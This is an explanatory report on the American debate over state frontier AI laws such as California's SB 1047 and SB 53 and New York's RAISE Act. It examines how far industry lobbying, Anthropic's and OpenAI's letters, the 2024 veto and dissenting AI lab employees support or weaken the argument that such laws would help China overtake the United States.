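# Divisions within the AI industry and the China race argument against state frontier AI laws

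## The China race argument against state AI laws

Since 2024, several American states have debated laws on the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted them. Much of the AI industry lobbied against these bills, arguing in part that state regulation of American developers would help China overtake the United States. This argument, the race objection, is that such laws impose a unilateral handicap, a burden on American developers but not on their Chinese rivals.

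The industry did not stay united behind the argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. Employees of several AI laboratories publicly contradicted their employers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) came to support some state laws, and investors funded both sides. Legislators therefore heard conflicting answers from the people best placed to know how a law would affect an AI company. This disagreement raises doubts about the warning that state laws would cripple AI companies. It does not necessarily discredit the whole race argument, which has several parts, because companies know much more about some of them than about others.

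### What a frontier AI law requires

Frontier AI laws cover the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models and the catastrophic risks from those models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Most state AI bills address other issues, such as discrimination by automated systems.

The central duty is to publish a safety framework explaining how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules, including six state bills, up to June 2026. Four duties appear in all nine: write a framework, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, take steps to reduce the risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. Many also require companies to report serious incidents, within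 72 hours in New York's case. States disagree more about outside checks. Illinois makes them compulsory, while California and New York only ask companies to disclose whether they used any.

Thresholds determine which companies have to do all this. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations of computation used to train a model. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), that number appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while the European Union chose 10^25, ten times lower. Computation is a rough proxy for danger, but a company can measure it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. The laws that followed use revenue instead of training cost. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank on data policy, California's SB 53 and New York's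 amended RAISE Act both limit the category of "large" frontier developer to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The people involved and the route of a bill

A state bill starts with a legislator, often with advocacy groups behind it. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53. Committees in one chamber examine the bill, the chamber votes, and the other chamber does the same. SB 53 took most of a year. According to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an entry in the legislative tracker Plural, Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, the Senate passed it on 28 May, the Assembly passed it on 12 September, and it became law on 29 September.

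After both chambers pass a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it. A veto kills the bill unless a supermajority of legislators overrides it. Governors can also bargain with legislators. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, which they did by the following March. Opponents therefore get several chances to make their case, and a company that has lost in both chambers can still lobby the governor.

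Developers can lobby under their own names or through trade associations, which lobby for many member companies but do not necessarily share each member's position. One such group, the Chamber of Progress, states in its press release *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. Trade associations also suit companies that would rather stay quiet. The Nation (2024) reported that during the fight over SB 1047, some AI companies let trade associations speak for them, while Google and Meta opposed the bill strongly and openly. Investors, who hold stakes in both large laboratories and startups, also lobby, as do employees, who have inside knowledge of a laboratory's safety work.

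### The premises, and the letters of 2024

Taken apart, the race objection runs like this:

1. Cost: the law imposes a real cost on American developers.
2. Delay: the cost slows down the development of their models.
3. Escape: Chinese developers do not bear it.
4. Security: the lead that America loses matters to its national security.
5. Federal action: a state should therefore leave the field to Washington.

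Cost and delay are worth keeping apart, because a company can spend money on compliance without releasing anything later than it otherwise would have.

Very few of the formal letters against SB 1047 contain the whole argument. In March 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and seven other associations told a Senate committee that the bill would hamstring the businesses whose technology might protect Californians from "dangerous models developed in territories beyond California's control". In August the coalition used sharper wording, warning Assembly members in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that SB 1047 "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI", countries that might not follow the same rules. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeated the passage in its September request for a veto. These trade letters came about as close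 as any to the full argument, describing a burden on businesses, foreign developers beyond the law's reach and a lost lead, but they didn't estimate the delay or name China.

Other associations were vaguer. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, wrote that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security" and direct users to "less safe foreign models". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, wrote in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would "stifle positive U.S. advancements", but did not mention foreign rivals. The Chamber had named China that July in a statement to a US Senate committee, while asking Congress to override state privacy laws. NetChoice (2024) and seven allied groups complained of "burdensome compliance costs" and used Europe, not China, as their cautionary example.

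Critics raised China more readily outside the official correspondence. The R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, a commentary from a signatory of the NetChoice letter, discussed the bill in the context of China "looking to race ahead". Kelly (2024) made the full argument in a newspaper column, *States Play a Critical Role in America's AI Success*. He wrote that SB 1047 "risks handing China an advantage in the global tech race" and invoked the moon landing (OpenAI made its own Space Race comparison in a 2025 letter about SB 53). Doug Kelly runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that received $38 million from Meta in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. According to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, the group spent between $150,000 and $190,000 on Facebook ads from February to June 2024, and one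 ad called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

The difference in tone probably reflects the audience. A governor is accountable for a state's economy, and most of these letters to Newsom warned of damage to California's. The race with China was already a standard theme in Washington. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces how it grew from an occasional talking point into a position that government, military and technology bodies promoted together. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House under its own name that state rules could damage American competitiveness and national security.

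### Three arguments that travel with it

Fortune (2024) reported that opponents of SB 1047 made the China argument alongside warnings about startups and open-source software. Letters to legislators add complaints about inconsistent state rules and companies leaving California. A legislator weighing the China argument has to separate it from these others, which can succeed or fail without it.

The patchwork argument is about differences between states, and it doesn't depend on competition with China. Even fifty mild laws could be expensive to follow if each had its own definitions and deadlines. The remedy is either for states to match their rules (harmonisation) or for federal law to override them (preemption). Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counts more than 1,100 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2025, but that figure covers every AI subject, and most bills don't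 pass. There are far fewer state laws on frontier AI, and California and New York now use the same thresholds.

The thresholds resolve the direct worry about startups, because a company with under $500 million in revenue is not a large frontier developer. Startups could still be harmed indirectly. Many build on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and a developer that fears liability for other people's modifications may stop releasing them. The U.S. Chamber made this point in 2024. It is a serious concern about competition, but it doesn't support the race objection well. R Street warned that SB 1047 would create monopolies by leaving startups dependent on a few Big Tech companies. A law that did only that would strengthen some of the companies the United States relies on in the race.

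The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) predicted that developers would move to "other states or nations", while the California Chamber, in its March letter, mentioned only other states. If a laboratory moved from San Francisco to Austin, California would lose tax revenue but the United States as a whole would lose nothing. The laboratory may not avoid the law by moving, since TIME reported that SB 1047 would have applied to every company operating in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

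### What a developer's conduct can show

Companies are well placed to judge a law's cost and delay because they know what their safety staff already do, what a new duty would add, and whether a release would have to wait. Their behaviour is also evidence. If a developer already publishes a safety framework, a law that requires one adds little work. The California Chamber inadvertently gave an example in its floor alert, which noted that many of the coalition's members had signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments. In a letter TIME published the same month, four professors, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that large developers had already promised to do much of what SB 1047 would require.

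The industry can fairly reply that nobody can sue a company or fine it under the bill for falling short of a voluntary promise, so a firm might be happy to make the promise and still dread the law. Legal exposure is hard to estimate, and outsiders tend to count the paperwork instead. The most concrete estimate comes from a critic, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked several leading AI models to read the RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025 and estimate the work of compliance. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The method is crude, and Rinehart treats the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the bill was. But at $300 an hour, even the highest figure comes to about $843,000, which is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million in revenue.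 If the cost premise holds, the reason must be liability or delay.

How much a law delays developers depends heavily on how legislators draft it. The first version of SB 1047 required developers to determine that a model was safe before they began training it, and the California Chamber objected that nobody could determine this without training the model first. A duty to publish a framework does not delay training in this way. A company can therefore truthfully say that one bill would slow it down and another would not, so changing its position between the two need not be hypocritical.

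Evidence from one company also doesn't always apply to another. Anthropic keeps its models on servers under its control, while Meta has released models that anyone can download and that it cannot recall. Duties concerning what other people do with a model therefore burden Meta more, and Anthropic's comfort with them is poor evidence of how much they would burden Meta. A large company may even welcome a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself, which is one form of regulatory capture. It is also hard to know how far to discount advice from interested parties.

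American developers have no special knowledge about the escape premise, because it concerns Chinese law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) calls the picture of an unregulated Chinese industry largely a myth. Since 2023 China has required security assessments and algorithm filings for generative AI services offered to the public, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months for approval. But Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, also reports that Chinese regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing and that most leading models later cleared the filing process within weeks. Much of the Chinese regime controls political content. Chinese developers clearly bear regulatory burdens, but not necessarily the ones an American frontier AI law would impose.

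The dispute over the security premise is a strategic one about how much a lead of a few months would matter. Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular user ranking shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, and concludes that such a brief advantage doesn't justify giving up safety rules. A supporter of the race objection could cite the same numbers to argue that America has no time to spare. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think racing may make everyone less safe because it could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI. They also doubt that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. Anthropic has mostly sided with the rest of the industry on this premise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate in 2023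 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. Anthropic's support for a state law is therefore evidence that the law's costs are not crippling, but not that the race is unimportant.

The argument is weakest where it calls for federal action, because a federal law with the same duties would handicap American developers just as much. To justify that step, it also needs the patchwork argument or the view that national security is a federal responsibility. A company can hold either view while accepting all the states' requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

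## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 was the first frontier AI bill to reach an American governor's desk, and the developers it would have regulated disagreed about it publicly. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting about half of them, told Governor Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill, which is evidence against the claim that a divided industry loses its fights over state laws.

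### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

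The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also qualified.

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol". Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill prohibited release if the risk was still unreasonable. From 2026, it required an annual outside compliance audit and an annual statement to the state's attorney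 general, signed by a senior officer. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and it extended whistleblower protections to contractors.

If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The bill did not cap damages. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's protocol with those of developers of similar models.

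The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it exempted products whose federal contracts strictly conflicted with it. It also required developers to consider guidance from the federal government's U.S. AI Safety Institute.

### Ten rounds of amendment

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and legislators had amended it ten times by 22 August, according to FastDemocracy's bill record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

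The June version of the bill demanded more of developers than the final one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described a new Frontier Model Division that would review developers' annual certifications, accredit auditors and charge fees. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk, which sounds closer to a guarantee than the final text's "reasonable care". Still, the committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous", because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. They also estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used only about a tenth of the computation needed for the bill to apply.

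The same staff identified a problem with how the bill treated fine-tuning. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified model unless the modification used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train a covered model. But OpenAI had reported that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The staff estimated that at around 200,000 tokens (short chunks of text), compared with perhaps 13 trillion in the original training of GPT-4. Someone could therefore change a model substantially with little computation, and the original developer would still be responsible for it. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after every modification below the threshold. Meta was the most exposed to this risk because its models could be downloaded.

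In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and narrowed the state's proposed power to act before harm occurred. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a nine-member board and the existing Government Operations Agency would take over some of the oversight. Trade associations still objected. On 23 August a coalition that included CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, acknowledged changes on perjury and the timing of training but told Assembly members that most of its core concerns remained, beginning with "untenable liability risks".

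### Meta, Google and OpenAI

In Meta's June letter to Wiener, deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The first objection concerned the science of testing, which was immature, and the second concerned the fine-tuning problem. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes a third objection, that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". In the passages the two outlets quoted, Sherman did not mention China or compare California with anywhere else.

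According to The Markup, Google told lawmakers that the bill would leave California among the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for building and releasing AI. A Reuters report on ThePrint attributes a similar remark to Meta. Such a disadvantage for California would not necessarily be one for the United States.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, tied the bill to China much more directly than either company did. He told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, overseas open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models on a ranking he had helped devise were already Chinese. The bill failed, and by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese anyway. This shows that American open models could lose their lead without SB 1047, though it doesn't refute Stoica, since the bill might have brought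 the change sooner.

OpenAI came closest to making the full race objection. On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that AI's implications for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" required federal regulation of frontier models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, which would weaken the state's contribution to America's technological lead. He mentioned China once, when arguing for a different proposal, a clear federal framework, which he said would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". Kwon relied mainly on the federal premise. He asserted the cost and delay premises without estimating either, and did not discuss what Chinese developers have to do under their own laws.

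OpenAI also had a reason for preferring federal regulation that was unrelated to competition. Kwon argued that the experts on the chemical, biological and nuclear risks covered by the bill work in federal agencies, and that states competing to hire them would dilute the expertise and fragment policy. The point about expertise is fair, but SB 1047 would have made developers do the testing and referred them to federal guidance. The federal alternative was also thin, since nothing Kwon cited required developers to prevent a catastrophe. He pointed to voluntary commitments, an executive order and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his own description, those bills would back the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen the AI workforce.

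### Anthropic's two letters

In July Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as written but would if the Legislature adopted all of the company's proposed amendments. Its main argument was that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency might prescribe the wrong methods. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety framework, and the first product launch under it had still exposed many ambiguities. The company wanted the state to require each developer to have a framework, let the developer decide its contents, punish dishonesty about it, and hold the developer liable if a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe.

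Anthropic also responded to the race objection, saying it was "optimistic" that the bill would not "impede US competitiveness" if its amendments were adopted. It had applied its own framework to two major launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. The final bill met some of Anthropic's requests more fully than others.

| Anthropic's request in July | In the final bill? |
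|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though some of its powers went to another agency |
| Limit state action before any harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: the main penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Yes |
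| Drop rules on uniform pricing of models and computing | Yes |
| Drop customer checks for cloud providers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No |
| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees | No |

On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. He said that the burden on "companies like ours" was probably feasible and that Anthropic's early worries about innovation had shrunk a great deal. His remaining concerns included ambiguous audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, and he did not mention China or American competitiveness.

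OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less about federalism than their positions on the bill suggest. Amodei accepted that catastrophic risks touch national security and "might be best handled at the federal level". He looked to California because Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, when serious misuse might be one to three years away. OpenAI treated existing federal efforts as enough progress to justify waiting. Legislators did not need to know anything about AI to judge which company was right about Congress.

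The Anthropic letters are useful but limited evidence about cost. Anthropic had experience only with its own voluntary policy, and the fine-tuning problem barely affected it. It also stood to gain from the bill. Amodei noted that some companies still had no framework and that others had been vague about theirs, and the bill would have forced those rivals to catch up. But most of the amendments Anthropic wanted would have reduced the duties of every large developer. That fits poorly with a plan to burden competitors, though it is consistent with wanting a law that would cost Anthropic very little.

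### Musk's support and Wiener's use of the split

Musk wrote on X on 26 August 2024 that it was a tough call but that, all things considered, California should probably pass the bill. His support appeared to go against his own interest, since the bill would probably have covered xAI's coming models. But he had wanted AI regulation for years, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists him among the signatories of the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He was also suing OpenAI at the time. He did not say what compliance would cost xAI, so his post gives a legislator better evidence of his opinions than of the bill's burden.

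In July, Wiener complained to Fortune about the bitter fight between AI safety experts and venture capitalists, saying he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is". By August he was using the developers' disagreements to his advantage. When the Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August, he announced that the amendments met the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, which portrayed the remaining opponents as unwilling to accept concessions. He had made a similar point about Meta in June, when, according to the Washington Examiner, he warned that some in the tech sector opposed AI regulation "no matter how limited or narrow".

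Wiener was sharper with OpenAI. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports his complaint that the company had not criticised a single provision. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* adds that he dismissed the threat of companies leaving California as a "tired argument". He was mostly right about OpenAI's letter. Kwon objected to who would enforce the safety protocols and said little about whether OpenAI could follow them, while Anthropic had gone through the bill section by section. Anthropic's letter was more useful to a legislator trying to learn what burdens the law would impose, whatever position it took.

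### Democrats in Congress

The opponents hardest for Wiener to dismiss came from his own party. On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent him a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She mainly argued that the tests the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters while ignoring existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

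Like the U.S. Chamber, she expected that liability for other people's misuse would stop large companies from releasing open models, and she concluded that the bill could have "a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI, especially in California". Her argument is better than most of the trade associations' because she explained how the harm would occur, though she named no foreign rival in making it. She also warned that mandatory "kill switches" would scare entrepreneurs away from building on AI models, but the June version of the bill had already limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control.

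Other members of California's delegation joined Lofgren in a letter to Newsom on 15 August. OpenAI drew on it in its own letter six days later, citing Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The members still objected to the amended bill. In a 19 August letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited Wiener with improving the bill but said that "substantial problems" remained.

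### The votes and the veto

The bill passed both houses by wide margins. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day. A split among the developers can't explain the bill's early success, because the Senate first voted before Meta's letter and before either of Anthropic's. Between May and August, the number of senators voting no rose from one to nine, even though the bill had become milder and a leading developer had become more favourable to it, which makes it harder to argue that the split helped.

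Overriding a veto in California requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, so the decision was effectively the governor's.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention China, foreign competitors or competitiveness, and it uses the word "race" only once, to refer to a race to regulate. Newsom boasts that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he comes closest to the industry's economic case when he worries about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

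Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size. He argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system without considering whether it was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading and could adapt as the technology changed.

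Newsom's veto gave the industry the result it wanted, but he rejected the central argument of OpenAI, the developer that had emphasized national security most. To those who said that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, he wrote "I disagree", and he added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

In a statement after the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. The complaint has some merit, because if small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is a broader law, which would have alarmed the industry far more. Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025 also casts doubt on his objection about model size, because that law selects developers by computation and revenue. The veto message doesn't mention China, but official reasons are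 not always the real ones, and the omission doesn't prove that nobody in the governor's office was thinking about it.

### Why a divided industry was not enough

Developers had publicly contradicted one another in the same week, and the governor still vetoed the bill. Disagreement inside the industry was not enough to get a frontier AI law enacted. The case is weaker evidence on whether the disagreement damaged the race objection, because the governor did not rely on that objection.

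The industry's split may have been too lopsided, and support for the bill too weak, to matter. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the trade associations opposed the bill. Support came from a post by Musk, a letter from Anthropic that hedged its own conclusion, and employees of several laboratories who urged Newsom to sign, against their employers' positions. Anthropic may even have supplied material for the veto. Amodei had told Newsom that methods of reducing catastrophic risk were in "a state of rapid evolution" and that regulation should be "very adaptable". Newsom wrote that those methods were "rapidly evolving" and that "adaptability is critical". The idea was common enough that he need not have taken it from Anthropic, but the most supportive letter he received from any developer did contain reasons he could use to refuse. A firm endorsement would have been harder to use that way, though it is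 impossible to know from this case whether it would have changed the outcome. The comparison with SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed outright, is inconclusive because that bill was also less demanding.

The second possible explanation is the weight of the bill's requirements, and it has decent support. SB 1047 included compulsory audits, shutdown requirements, a ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable risks, and unpredictable liability. Newsom's complaint about "stringent standards" fits this explanation, though his worry about small models does not. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also fits, because it said that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier attempt. A year before, Amodei had been less harsh, telling Newsom that the amended bill's burden was feasible and its remaining problems manageable. Both statements can be true, since a company may be able to comply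 with a badly designed rule. But a legislator who read only the later one would underestimate how close Anthropic had come to supporting SB 1047.

The opposition of prominent Democrats probably mattered as well. Lofgren had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The same eight words appear in Newsom's veto message, which also shares her preference for addressing present harms over hypothetical ones and her demand for a scientific basis. A shared phrase doesn't prove influence, but the veto message is much closer to Lofgren's argument about evidence than to OpenAI's about national security. Her opposition also meant that Newsom could refuse the bill without appearing to choose technology companies over his party. But the party was as divided as the industry, and the Democratic-controlled Legislature in Sacramento had passed the bill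 by wide margins.

Newsom may not have needed much persuading. At a symposium in May, before Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic had sent the letters described here, he warned that the state could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated and chased "a shiny object", according to The Markup. He also said that California had an obligation to lead. After the veto he convened a working group of experts to advise on how it should do so, and he signed the bill that followed from their report.

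## AI company employees who contradicted their employers

On 9 September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies publicly urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and some of the signers still worked for them. Legislators, who usually learn a company's position on a bill from its executives and lobbyists, could now also hear from people who had worked inside the laboratories.

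### The September 2024 statement

According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, the signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for those risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. They did not discuss China or estimate the bill's cost in the passages that reporters quoted.

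Axios put the number of signers at around 120, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put it at 113. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), claimed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in their press release on the veto, without mentioning that some were former employees.

About a third of the 120 signers were contradicting an employer. Tech.co quotes a San Francisco Standard report that 37 worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The rest had left those companies or worked for others. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed, but Anthropic's chief executive had already told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, signed after Musk had endorsed the bill. Some people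 signed anonymously, though Tech.co does not say how many.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI staff had reason to be careful about speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising it. In the passage that Futurism reproduced, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

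Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* records that he admitted the exit documents had contained a provision allowing this and said he had not known about it. OpenAI then announced that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, Windows Central reported.

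On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models but have only weak obligations to share what they know with governments. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

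The thirteen signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked them to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, and the only current laboratory employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

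### Saunders and Kokotajlo against OpenAI

Two of the June signers, William Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly on its policy staff, later attacked the company's position on SB 1047 directly. They wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers on 22 August, the day after OpenAI's own letter. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that its complaints about the bill "don't seem in good faith".

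They argued that the federal measures OpenAI preferred were no substitute for the bill, and that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed meaningful rules of its own. Like Bengio and Hinton, they pointed out that developers, including OpenAI, had already voluntarily committed to most of what the bill required. They said the main difference was that the bill would hold companies to those commitments.

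Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fear that developers would flee California "contrived", because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state and because OpenAI had made the same threat about the European Union's AI Act and had not followed through. The first reason is better, since the AI Act had entered into force only that month and the European example proved little at the time. They did not mention China or answer OpenAI's claim that AI regulation was a matter of national security.

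Their most specific charge was that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures. Kokotajlo had told The Markup earlier that month that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He said SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. His claim about the bill is doubtful if he meant the bill as written, which would not have covered GPT-4. Even the most advanced models of mid-2024 were far below its computing threshold.

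The charge also complicates the two men's point about voluntary commitments, because a law that repeats a promise adds little burden only if the company already keeps that promise. If OpenAI was skipping its own approval step, a law enforcing the step would sometimes delay a release, as a supporter of the race objection could fairly point out. But OpenAI accepted that delay when it wrote the procedure, so it is hard to describe the delay as crippling.

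Responding to Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Markup that company policy protects employees' right to raise issues, including with state and federal agencies. In the remarks The Markup published, she addressed the charge that OpenAI silenced its staff but did not say whether the release in India had broken the rules.

### What employees can and cannot know

Safety staff know whether their company follows its own procedures, what tests it runs and whether it has ever held a release until the results were in. Outsiders find this hard to learn. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) wrote in their analysis of SB 53 that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models without information from insiders.

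The September signers disagreed with Meta and Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had said that the necessary standards and tests did not exist. The two sides may have meant different things, because a developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen and still be unable to show that nobody will ever get such help from it. The signers were credible when they said that companies could run the tests. But a court would decide how good the tests had to be to count as "reasonable care", and most researchers have no special skill in predicting courts. Keele, as a company's chief lawyer, was better placed than most of the signers to judge that question.

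The signers' views were less informative about the cost of compliance. A researcher may know how many people work on evaluations, but is unlikely to know what the company expects to spend on audits, lawyers and insurance. A feasible task can also be expensive. Only three of the 37 dissenting employees worked at Meta, whose downloadable models left it the most exposed to the bill.

Employees know no more about Chinese regulation or national strategy than their executives do. Many AI researchers follow Chinese papers and models closely, so their opinion on how far behind China is may be useful, but they could not have told Newsom whether Beijing would restrain its own developers.

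### How much weight the signatures deserve

The September statement had 15 signers from OpenAI and 19 from Google DeepMind. Each company employed well over a thousand people, so the signers made up less than 2 percent of the staff at either one. They were also volunteers, and people alarmed about AI were the most likely to sign. The statement shows that informed dissent existed inside the companies that opposed the bill, but it does not show what the typical employee thought.

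People who did not sign the statement did not necessarily support their employer's position. Some probably did, but others may not have heard of the statement, may not have cared about the bill, or may have been afraid to sign. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms only that spring, and in July a group of former employees had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate its nondisclosure agreements.

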